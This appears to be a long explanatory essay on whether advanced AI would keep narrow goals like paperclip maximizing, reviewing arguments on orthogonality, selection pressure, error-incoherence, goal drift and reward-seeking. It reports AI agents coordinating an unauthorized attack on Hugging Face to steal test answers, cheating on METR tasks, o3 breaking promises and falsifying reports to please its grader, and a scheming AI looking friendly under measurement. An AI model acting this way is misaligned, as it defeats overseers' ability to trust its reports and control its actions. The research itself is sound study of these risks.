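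Müller and Cannon consider an AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily imagine it working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the AI could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

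Häggström answers that an agent can consider an idea without coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any idea that people can, but intelligence also helps an agent reject false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad as long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", an AI that aims to win at Go can agree that killing everyone is bad and still have no reason to care.

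Häggström expects a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. He thinks it would rarely or never change the goal except under pressure from other agents. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that an agent that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

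Häggström admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is partly what the dispute is about. He also has to explain why people, the only general intelligences anyone has studied, change their aims when they reflect. He suggests that people are confused about what they want and try out different aims until one suits them, whereas a superintelligence would know its own goal. This fits an agent with a utility function written in its code, but it is less convincing for an AI whose goals come from training, because such an AI might be as unsure of its goals as people are of theirs.

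Häggström accepts that Müller and Cannon's conclusion could be right if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

Even then, people's survival would depend on what the moral truths were. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that it is right to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do this inefficiently, so a superintelligence that acted on this truth would turn people, and everything else it could reach, into something that felt more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and their descendants and use almost everything else to produce pleasure. An AI fully committed to maximizing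 pleasure would have no reason to leave them the galaxy.

Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point could settle almost anywhere, and if there is a single compelling morality, it can settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of stable places, in which case designers would have to find out which are good for people and start the AI near one of them.

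### The cost of a narrow goal in a race

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that no argument can force an agent to become moral, but argues that agents with narrow goals will lose to rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. To win, a paperclip maximizer would have to learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else, while keeping its concept of a paperclip through every revision of its world view. It would also have to keep wanting paperclips after it understood how it came to want them, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay calls this burden an "alignment tax" and predicts that even a small one will matter in a long enough contest.

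Land's idea starts from a list of drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published in 2008. Omohundro expected almost any advanced AI to have these drives, which include self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Most writers treat them as instrumental goals, but Land thinks they are the only final goals that matter. He argues that nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Eating, for example, began as a way to stay alive, and people now do it for pleasure. Land regards intelligence as the greatest of these drives because it improves every other means to an end, and he expects minds that seek it for its own sake to outcompete other minds.

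*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI without the overhead of making useless paperclips would gradually become better at existing than AIs with it, and would eventually displace them. The paper compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it will not right itself.

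*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* cites human history as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Evolution gave people urges that helped their ancestors eat, mate and explore the next valley, and those urges now lead them to build rockets and particle colliders. This suggests that intelligence can change what an evolved mind cares about. But the essay also mentions birth control, monasteries and people who ruin their lives over chess. None of these helps anyone leave more descendants, so they are poor evidence that competition quickly removes goals that don't help their owners compete.

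Yudkowsky responds to this kind of argument by saying that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to value curiosity or power for their own sake. It only has to know at least as well as its critics do when research, such as studying electromagnetism, will lead to more paperclips. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses a more general form of this idea, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption and traces to Christiano. On this assumption, a paperclip maximizer and an agent that wants happiness can fight, trade and expand in the same way, and differ only in what they build in the end.

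*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* answers that using an instrumental goal once is different from having motives that stay stable through every surprise. That may be so, but the strength of the objection depends on how much an agent's goal slows its growth. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a rival each start with a kilogram of machinery and compete only by growing. The observable universe contains roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter, so an agent that kept doubling would run out of matter after about 176 doublings. If the paperclip maximizer grows one part in a million more slowly, it will have 99.99% as much as its rival by then. It will have about 30% as much if it grows 1% more slowly, and about five millionths as much if it grows 10% more slowly.

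Storing a simple goal and translating it into physics both take few resources, so the first figure seems about right for them. Preventing copies from drifting away from the goal could take far more. Carlsmith notes that agents that don't care what their descendants value can avoid using those resources. And if the rivals fight, even a small lead could be decisive.

The selection argument also requires rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the real crux, and accepts that a system with a narrow goal might grow fast enough to disable all of them. It argues that even then, the winner would need a great deal of intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model. That seems right, but it shows only that the winner would have to stay intelligent. A paperclip maximizer would have good reason to do so, since its collapse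 would mean fewer paperclips.

Selection also takes time. Even if every paperclip maximizer eventually lost to something else, one that lasted a few centuries could turn the Earth into paperclips first.

### Locusts and simple replicators

Carlsmith describes agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maximizer can't fully copy their strategy. When locusts reach a galaxy, they might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer could keep up by doing the same, but if it did so everywhere, it would never make any paperclips. Two agents that want to use resources for something can agree not to waste them in a race, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn resources.

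Whether locusts would win depends on physics and warfare that nobody understands well. If defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than attacking it, an agent that arrives first can keep it with a small part of what it has. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space warfare favours the defender in most respects, but Carlsmith is wary of such confidence.

Land expects the most intelligent agents to win, but thinking uses energy. Suppose a probe that uses 20% of its energy on thinking gathers 10% more than one that uses 1%. If the simpler probe gathers 100 units, it has 99 left for making copies, while the cleverer one gathers 110 and has 88 left, so the simpler probe spreads faster. If the extra thought led to a new source of energy that doubled what the cleverer probe gathered, it would have 176 left and would win easily. Extra intelligence is therefore an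 advantage only while there are large discoveries left to make. Once technology has gone as far as physics allows, the best competitor might be the simplest machine that can copy itself and cross space.

A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* notes that ants are very successful without being clever. Small programs that replicated using almost no resources and copied useful tricks from one another might similarly outcompete a few brilliant agents. The reply is that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

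Carlsmith similarly thinks that locusts would have to be intelligent if they met intelligent opponents or new problems. But he accepts that something simple could spread widely, and he doubts that one ranking of competitors holds in every situation. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. So an intelligent species might lose to a simple replicator that it could easily have stopped earlier.

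### Who would be left with what

These arguments predict different final goals, but most of the goals have a large appetite for resources.

| Goal that prevails | Defended or discussed by | Demand for resources | Prospects for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original paperclip goal | Yudkowsky | Endless | Very poor, unless cooperation gets it more paperclips |
| A compromise with a few powerful agents | Miller and colleagues | Probably still endless | Good if people were a party to it and could verify it |
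| A common goal suited to surviving among many rivals | Miller and colleagues | Whatever survival requires | Poor, unless people remain useful allies |
| An objective morality | Müller and Cannon | Depends on the morality | Good or fatal, for the same reason |
| More intelligence | Land | Endless, for energy and computers | No protection |
| Spreading as fast as possible | Carlsmith, as a danger | Endless and immediate | Very poor, with no chance of a deal |

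If Land's prediction is right, the paperclip maximizer is a bad example, but AI is no safer. A mind that wants as much intelligence as possible can use the Earth for computers as readily as a paperclip maximizer can use it for steel. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges that it offers no guarantee of a future that is good for people. It disagrees with the usual picture about whether a universe without people would be worthless. It presents a universe full of thought and complexity as something to hope for, and suggests that this could have value even if people were no longer central to it. It also expects most near-term danger to come from powerful systems that pursue crude goals before they can reflect on them.

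The limits on goals hardly affect simple replicators, which don't need to store a description of a goal, keep a concept intact through a scientific revolution or prove that their successors are trustworthy. A virus, for example, turns its host's resources into copies of itself without having a final goal.

Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent the worst competitors from arising or growing too strong, for instance by banning the creation of agents with locust-like values. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, although the necessary control could become tyrannical or leave civilization stagnant. That control would also remove much of the competitive pressure that is supposed to wear down narrow goals. An AI that held it and wanted paperclips could go on wanting them for as long as it stayed in charge.

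## Are bounded agents coherent enough to maximize anything?

The arguments about self-modification and competition assume that an AI has a goal it can protect, trade or lose. Critics object that real systems have too little computing power to work this way. On their view, such systems act on habits learned in training and have no separate goal that the rest of the system works toward. If so, the paperclip maximizer may be a poor model of any AI that people will build.

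### Planners and learned shortcuts

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this objection in terms of computation. He starts with a planner made of three separate parts. A world model predicts the results of each possible action, a reward function scores the predictions, and a planning procedure picks the action with the best score. Engineers could replace the reward function without changing the other parts. Millidge says people who thought about advanced AI before the rise of deep learning assumed a design like this.

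Many systems trained by reinforcement learning have no such parts. Training adjusts a neural network until it maps situations directly to actions, without working out the consequences. The reward function shapes these mappings, so a network trained to make paperclips may be useless for making staples. Some networks don't even have a general model of the world, because they learned only the facts that mattered for one reward.

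Engineers accept this because shortcuts take little computation to run. Suppose a factory robot has 10 possible actions at each step and looks six steps ahead. A planner that checks every sequence has to examine a million before each move. Suppose a trained network uses only as much computation per move as checking one sequence, but training it took as much as checking 10 billion. After about 10,000 moves, or less than three hours at one move a second, the network will have used less computation than the planner, even counting its training. But if the factory switches to making staples, the network has to be retrained, while the planner needs only a new reward function.

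Millidge concludes that full orthogonality takes a lot of resources, because the agent has to keep information and methods that its current goal doesn't need. He expects real systems to fall somewhere between complete flexibility and complete specialization. The amount of resources generality requires could also determine whether the future holds one very general AI or a huge number of narrow ones.

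His argument is about switching goals while an agent runs. He distinguishes this from the orthogonality thesis, which claims that engineers could build an agent for any goal. The argument for catastrophe depends on an agent with one dangerous goal, whether or not the agent could switch to another. A network that could only make paperclips would be no safer than a planner, and it would be harder to correct.

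Shortcuts might also make AI safer because an agent with only practised responses would probably not know how to take over the world, something no network has been able to practise. To be dangerous on that scale, it would have to cope with situations unlike any in its training, and planning helps with that. But current language models can reason in words before they act, and they take on a new goal whenever a user types one in. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that these models can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have.

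Another reader of the essay drew the uncomfortable conclusion that, if training makes some goals easy to compute and others hard, a chatbot should be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power. By the same reasoning, seeking power should be the easier goal to align with for a system trained on long strategy games, and friendly conversation the harder one.

### Values as a guide to what matters

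In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that a single overriding goal would cripple an intelligent agent. No agent can examine every line of play in chess, and the real world has no list of legal moves. Animals cope because evolution has given them many partial values, such as hunger, fear and a dislike of bitter tastes, which direct their attention to what is relevant. These values often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage because an animal creeping towards food can drop its plan and run when it hears a twig snap.

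In his view, an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have discarded these filters. It could never finish listing the obstacles to its plans, such as rust, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, let alone plan for each one.

Heylighen argues that language models get their filters from human writing. They generate each step of a plan as a plausible continuation of the text so far, and people rarely write about murder as a sensible next step. A model asked to maximize paperclip production would look into machinery and materials, and he puts the probability of it suggesting feeding people into the factory at zero.

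The argument about obstacles would also imply that paperclip companies can't function, since they have to deal with rust and rodents without a complete list of possible obstacles. Chess programs have winning as their only goal, and they manage without examining every sequence of moves. A paperclip maximizer would certainly need rules of thumb about what deserves its attention, but it could keep a fear of fire simply because fires destroy paperclips.

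Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, because they do learn human norms along with human knowledge. But developers then train these models to complete tasks, and experiments are needed to find out whether the models always follow those norms when they get in the way of a task.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed in 2023 that the more intelligent an entity is, the less coherent it tends to be, meaning that a single goal explains less of what it does. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it, he asked volunteers with research training to rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the volunteers who ranked coherence often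 disagreed with each other, and they may have ranked clever entities as less coherent only because cleverer plans are harder to follow.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They gave an AI the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the AI's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual results scatter around their average. The team's main measure is variance's share of the total:

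error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose an AI is told to order 100 boxes of wire. If it always orders 110, its average is wrong by 10, so its bias² is 100, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. It behaves as though it wanted the wrong number of boxes. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average is right, so its bias² is 0, its variance is 100 and its error-incoherence is 1. It behaves as though it had no settled aim. If it orders 100 half the time and 120 the other half, its bias² and variance are both 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

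The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about the models' own attitudes, for example to being switched off. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Sonnet 4 switched between two options almost every time on one question about being disconnected, which the team picked because the answers varied so much.

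The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, the models' errors were more scattered when they had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

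A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it much more, since the average of 10 independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and start again.

The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models from Meta were not.

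In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, or scatter, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The team infers that networks learn what to aim at sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

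Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers choose badly, which an AI could learn and pursue very consistently, so they want more research on how training goals go wrong.

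### What a share of the error leaves out

A critic objected in February 2026 that variance can make up nearly all of a tiny error. If variance contributes 0.001 to an AI's error and bias contributes 0.000001, its error-incoherence is 99.9%, yet it almost never misses its target. The critic saw no reason to expect such an AI to be bad at pursuing goals contrary to people's interests. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, so it is perfectly coherent by this measure.

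The problem is easy to see in the programming tasks, where each test ends in a pass or a fail. If an AI passes a particular test with probability *p*, the definitions give

bias² = (1 − *p*)² and variance = *p* × (1 − *p*)

These add up to an error of 1 − *p*, so error-incoherence is *p*. An AI that passes the test nine times in ten scores 0.9 and one that passes it once in ten scores 0.1, so the more reliable AI counts as more incoherent. A high score is therefore no evidence that an AI is bad at pursuing goals. This doesn't explain the finding about length, though, because longer and shorter attempts at the same programming task did about equally well.

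The critic also thought the team had overstated its results on model size, since coherence held steady or improved as models grew in most of those experiments. In the bowl experiment, the smallest networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, and it would be odd to attribute that bias to a different goal. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to play at random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player makes different moves in different games, which the measure could treat as noise.

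The team accepted some of this criticism. One member agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because the team had studied only whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task. They adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence" and toned down their blog post, which they admitted writing in a hurry. They still maintained that larger models are not reliably more coherent in their errors, and that the effect of length is very robust.

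They also answered the numerical example by arguing that an AI whose errors are nearly all variance would be much better to have, because when its copies departed from their training, they would not all go in the same direction or keep going that way for long. If an AI secretly pursued its own goal, its errors would show up as bias. In an exchange with another defender of the paper, the critic noted that a scheming AI could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. This is a serious gap, since such an AI would have every reason to do well on tests.

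### How long agents stay on task

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and later ones can complete much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR has since judged some models likely to have reached 16 hours or more, though its tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. To finish a task of that length, an agent has to pursue one aim over many steps.

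Agents are still far from dependable on tasks of this length. If METR requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the same models' time horizon falls to 3 or 4 hours. But their failures aren't all random. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it passes half of its attempts on the mixed tasks, variance accounts for only a sixth of its error. The rest is bias, most of which presumably comes from tasks that GPT-5 can't do, so a large bias isn't proof of a wrong goal either.

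Cheating makes the newest figures harder to interpret. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts with suspected cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. An agent that cheats on a test may be consistently pursuing a high score.

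Researchers also test directly for goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told a model to maximize profits, for instance, then sent it news articles and emails that favoured cutting carbon emissions but never ordered it to change its goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but all four models drifted to some extent. As their history grew, the models became more prone to copying patterns from it, which seems to have contributed to the drift.

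*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. The newer models then took over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted. Several adopted its drift, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the tests. In one version, most models recognized their current goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they already held.

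*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies coding agents that are instructed to follow a rule. It identifies three likely causes of drift from that rule: pressure from the environment, accumulated context, and how well the rule fits the model's values. Drift doesn't show that an agent lacks a stable goal, because an agent that abandons its instructions may be returning to values that training made more basic.

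Drift is also not always bad for people. In another test, Menon and colleagues instructed an AI to put insured patients first in an emergency room, while deaths among the critically ill pushed it to treat the sickest first. The team also warns that agents which hold firmly to a goal could deceive people for longer and be harder to correct. Developers want agents that don't drift because they are more useful, but such agents would also be better able to pursue a bad goal.

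### Catastrophe without a perfect maximizer

An incident in 2026 is hard to describe as random failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. They aimed to steal the solutions to test tasks instead of solving them. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

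This counts against Heylighen's expectation that human norms will filter out such steps. It also shows that many agents can share an unwanted aim and stick to it for days, which the hot mess theory does not predict. But the aim was narrow, and nothing about it suggested that the agents wanted endless resources. It may well be an example of the badly chosen training goals for which Hägele and colleagues make an exception.

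An agent can be dangerous without being perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein allows that an agent's effective ability may be roughly its raw ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of raw ability and a coherent share of 90% has 9 units of effective ability. One with 100 units and a share of only 30% has 30, so it is much less coherent but more than three times as effective. People wiped out the dodo though no single goal of theirs required it. Sailors hunted the birds for food, and the animals they brought ashore ate the eggs.

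Incoherence is a bigger handicap in longer plans. An agent that has an even chance of completing each stage and can't repair its mistakes will complete ten stages about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that notices and fixes its errors will do far better. An agent with an open-ended goal would have a strong reason to get better at correcting errors, since everything it hoped to make later would depend on it. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that sufficiently intelligent entities might use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, and Taylor, reasoning from bounded rationality, expects something similar.

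If AI remains a hot mess, the main danger is accidents. An AI that blunders has no reason to hide its mistakes or resist being switched off, and developers will probably see many small failures before a large one. How bad an accident can get depends on what the AI controls. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake in a given year. We should expect about ten of them to make one. Society can absorb the losses if the systems run warehouses, but if they run laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, a single mistake could kill millions.

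Accidents and deliberate pursuit of a bad goal also call for different precautions. If a second AI has to approve every dangerous action, and each AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 100 times, both will err together only once in 10,000, provided their mistakes are independent. But this safeguard fails if both have learned the same bad goal, because the second AI will approve what the first proposes.

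## Does training favour simple, general objectives?

Two AI systems are likely to learn the same bad goal only if training tends to produce it. Training strengthens whatever motives lead to good scores, and developers don't pick an AI's goals for their short descriptions. A simple, open-ended goal may therefore never arise, even though it takes up little memory.

### Does compressing knowledge compress goals?

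The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that growing intelligence could by itself push an AI towards something like a paperclip maximizer, with a goal that it develops during training without anybody choosing it. In his view, intelligence largely consists of finding patterns, which let a mind describe the world more briefly. Someone who knows the law of gravity, for example, doesn't have to memorize the path of every planet. As an AI becomes more intelligent, it will tend to compress its picture of the world, and since it also has to represent its goals, the same pressure may compress them.

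Ngo then suggests that goals are simpler when an agent can judge them piece by piece and add up the scores. An agent can score a world full of paperclips by counting them, but to score a just society it has to consider how people's lives affect one another. Broad goals can also be simpler than narrow ones. An agent that wants paperclips only in one room needs a definition of a room that covers doorways and balconies. A physical limit, such as everywhere the agent could ever reach, is easier to define. Ngo concludes that the simplest goals probably resemble filling the universe with some small pattern that means nothing to people, which Yudkowsky calls a "squiggle".

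Ngo argues that training might not prevent this. An AI that covered its surroundings in squiggles would score badly, but one that understood its situation could behave well so that people would trust it later. It would then behave the same way whatever its final goal was, so if training also favours simpler internal structure, the goal could keep getting simpler without any visible change in behaviour. Ngo compares this to a person who starts out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness, decides that they matter only because they lead to pleasure, and ends up wanting to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

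Critics answer that a shorter description of a goal is not the same as a simpler goal. One imagines an AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. Once it learns about even numbers, it can describe its task more briefly, but it still picks from the same five numbers. By this reasoning, an AI that wanted people to flourish could represent flourishing more compactly without ever starting to want squiggles.

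Ngo replies with the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. To keep exactly that goal after learning the truth, this person would have to maintain a whole false picture of the world alongside the true one, including faked photographs from space. Adopting a similar goal, such as going into space, would be simpler. This is a fair point about goals that rest on a mistake, but many goals don't, and a similar goal is not usually the simplest one available.

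Another critic observes that more intelligent animals seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled paramecium, and a person wants more than a dog does. A capable mind may describe each goal more compactly, but it also acquires goals that a simpler mind could not have.

Ngo has since weakened the argument himself. If a mind compresses its knowledge too far, the knowledge becomes slow to use, which is why nobody works out everyday chemistry from particle physics. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers the facts about the park's animals and can organize them better. Ngo therefore expects intelligence to make a mind more systematic, but not necessarily smaller. He also takes seriously the possibility that AIs would resist large changes to their goals, even if resisting made them somewhat less capable.

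The pressure to save space is probably weak, because a goal takes up very little of a capable mind's memory. Yudkowsky guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would mainly value tiny squiggles, but said the true figure could be very different. He also said it wouldn't shock him if their goals were far more complicated than human ones.

Some evidence suggests that training favours complex policies, or rules for choosing actions, over simpler ones when the complex policies earn more reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) measures an agent's regret, which is roughly the reward it misses by not acting in the best way. Its theory predicts that reinforcement learning will begin with simple, high-regret policies and move on to complex, low-regret ones. In a small simulated grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while complexity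 rose. This doesn't refute Ngo, because even a simple goal can require a complex policy. But it is a reason not to assume that training favours the simplest option regardless of reward.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Aiming at reward is a simple objective that also scores well. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model is reward-seeking if it aims at what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want.

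People often confuse reward-seeking with reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes an AI that scored well in a boat-racing game by going round in circles. It was reward-hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. By contrast, suppose a coding model considers faking its test results and decides not to, only because the grader would probably notice. It is seeking reward but behaving as its designers intended.

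*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training should favour reward-seeking. On each attempt at a task, the AI either thinks about what the grader will reward or uses an approach specific to that task. Whichever earns more reward becomes more common, and the AI gets better at each by using it. What it learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) explains that in this framework, a well-rewarded behaviour also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations.

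When there is only one task, reward-seeking can win if it scores better at the start and the task-specific approach improves slowly, or if it starts with a lower score but improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks it has a further advantage, because a general strategy can gain from all of them, while a trick for one task gains mostly from that task.

As a simplified example with small numbers, suppose an AI makes 10,000 attempts during training and at first thinks about the grader in one attempt out of 1,000. This reward-seeking gets more reward at first, but after 100 attempts at a task the AI has perfected a specific trick for it, and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage on that task. Suppose also that reward-seeking takes over if the AI tries it about ten times while it still has the advantage.

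If all 10,000 attempts are at the same task, the advantage lasts for only 100 of them. The AI will probably not think about the grader in that time, so the specific trick wins. If the developers instead spread the same 10,000 attempts over 100 tasks, the advantage lasts throughout training. The AI tries reward-seeking about ten times, and if each success carries over fully to the other tasks, reward-seeking takes over on all of them.

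If a success counted only half as much on other tasks, this would take about 200 tasks and 20,000 attempts. With full carry-over, but with an AI that began by thinking about the grader only once in 10,000 attempts, it would take 1,000 tasks and 100,000 attempts. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. The boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and enough variety in the tasks can make reward-seeking win however rare it is at first.

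This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to earn more reward on average than the specific approaches do at first, and carry over between tasks at least as well. The essay acknowledges that parts of the model are unrealistic, including the assumption that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. One commenter objects that the model leaves out the resources needed to learn and keep a skill. If an AI can satisfy the grader only by being good at the task, thinking about the grader is extra work that may add nothing to its score.

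The same commenter notes that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks. General usefulness is therefore not a reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. A motive such as doing what the user wants could spread in the same way if graders reliably rewarded it. When they don't, an AI that follows the grader will get more reward than one that follows the user.

The theory has since become more general. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research studies misaligned behaviour in AI, and the co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The team checked the framework on several models and training methods, so the evidence for it isn't limited to simulation. They want to identify the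 pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause.

The starting probability of a motive matters as well as the variety. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies the motives that a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins, and describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. If a helpful motive is common at that stage and a reward-seeking one is very rare, developers may be able to finish training before the reward-seeking one overtakes it.

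### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

A reward-seeking model and an obedient one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so it is hard to tell whether a real model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, had a language model write thousands of fake documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, and then trained the model they were studying on them. They did this instead of just stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

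Each model learned about two parties that wanted opposite things. For example, one copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues had first tried describing only one party's preference, but the models tended to infer that everybody else wanted the same thing. A model that learns about two opposed parties has to choose between them.

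The team compared how often the two copies used a given style:

gap = rate when the grader wants it − rate when the other party wants it

Suppose the copy whose grader wants single quotation marks uses them 70% of the time, and the copy whose grader wants double ones uses single ones 30% of the time. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model ignored both parties the gap would be about zero, and if it sided with the leadership the gap would be negative. (For most results the team used a related measure, log-odds, which doesn't shrink when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.)

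To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The team thinks this model had learned its role less thoroughly than the others.

They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those other parties conflicted, the gap changed much less. If later versions were just better at absorbing documents, every gap should have widened, so that alone is unlikely to explain the trend. The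 trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer exercises.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other set taught it the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

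| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it was given any documents, the later version had broken the promise at about the same 87% rate, so the documents stating that OpenAI's leadership required honesty made little difference. Those stating that the grader required honesty made it keep the promise most of the time. Both sets made the earlier version more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator, produced the same pattern.

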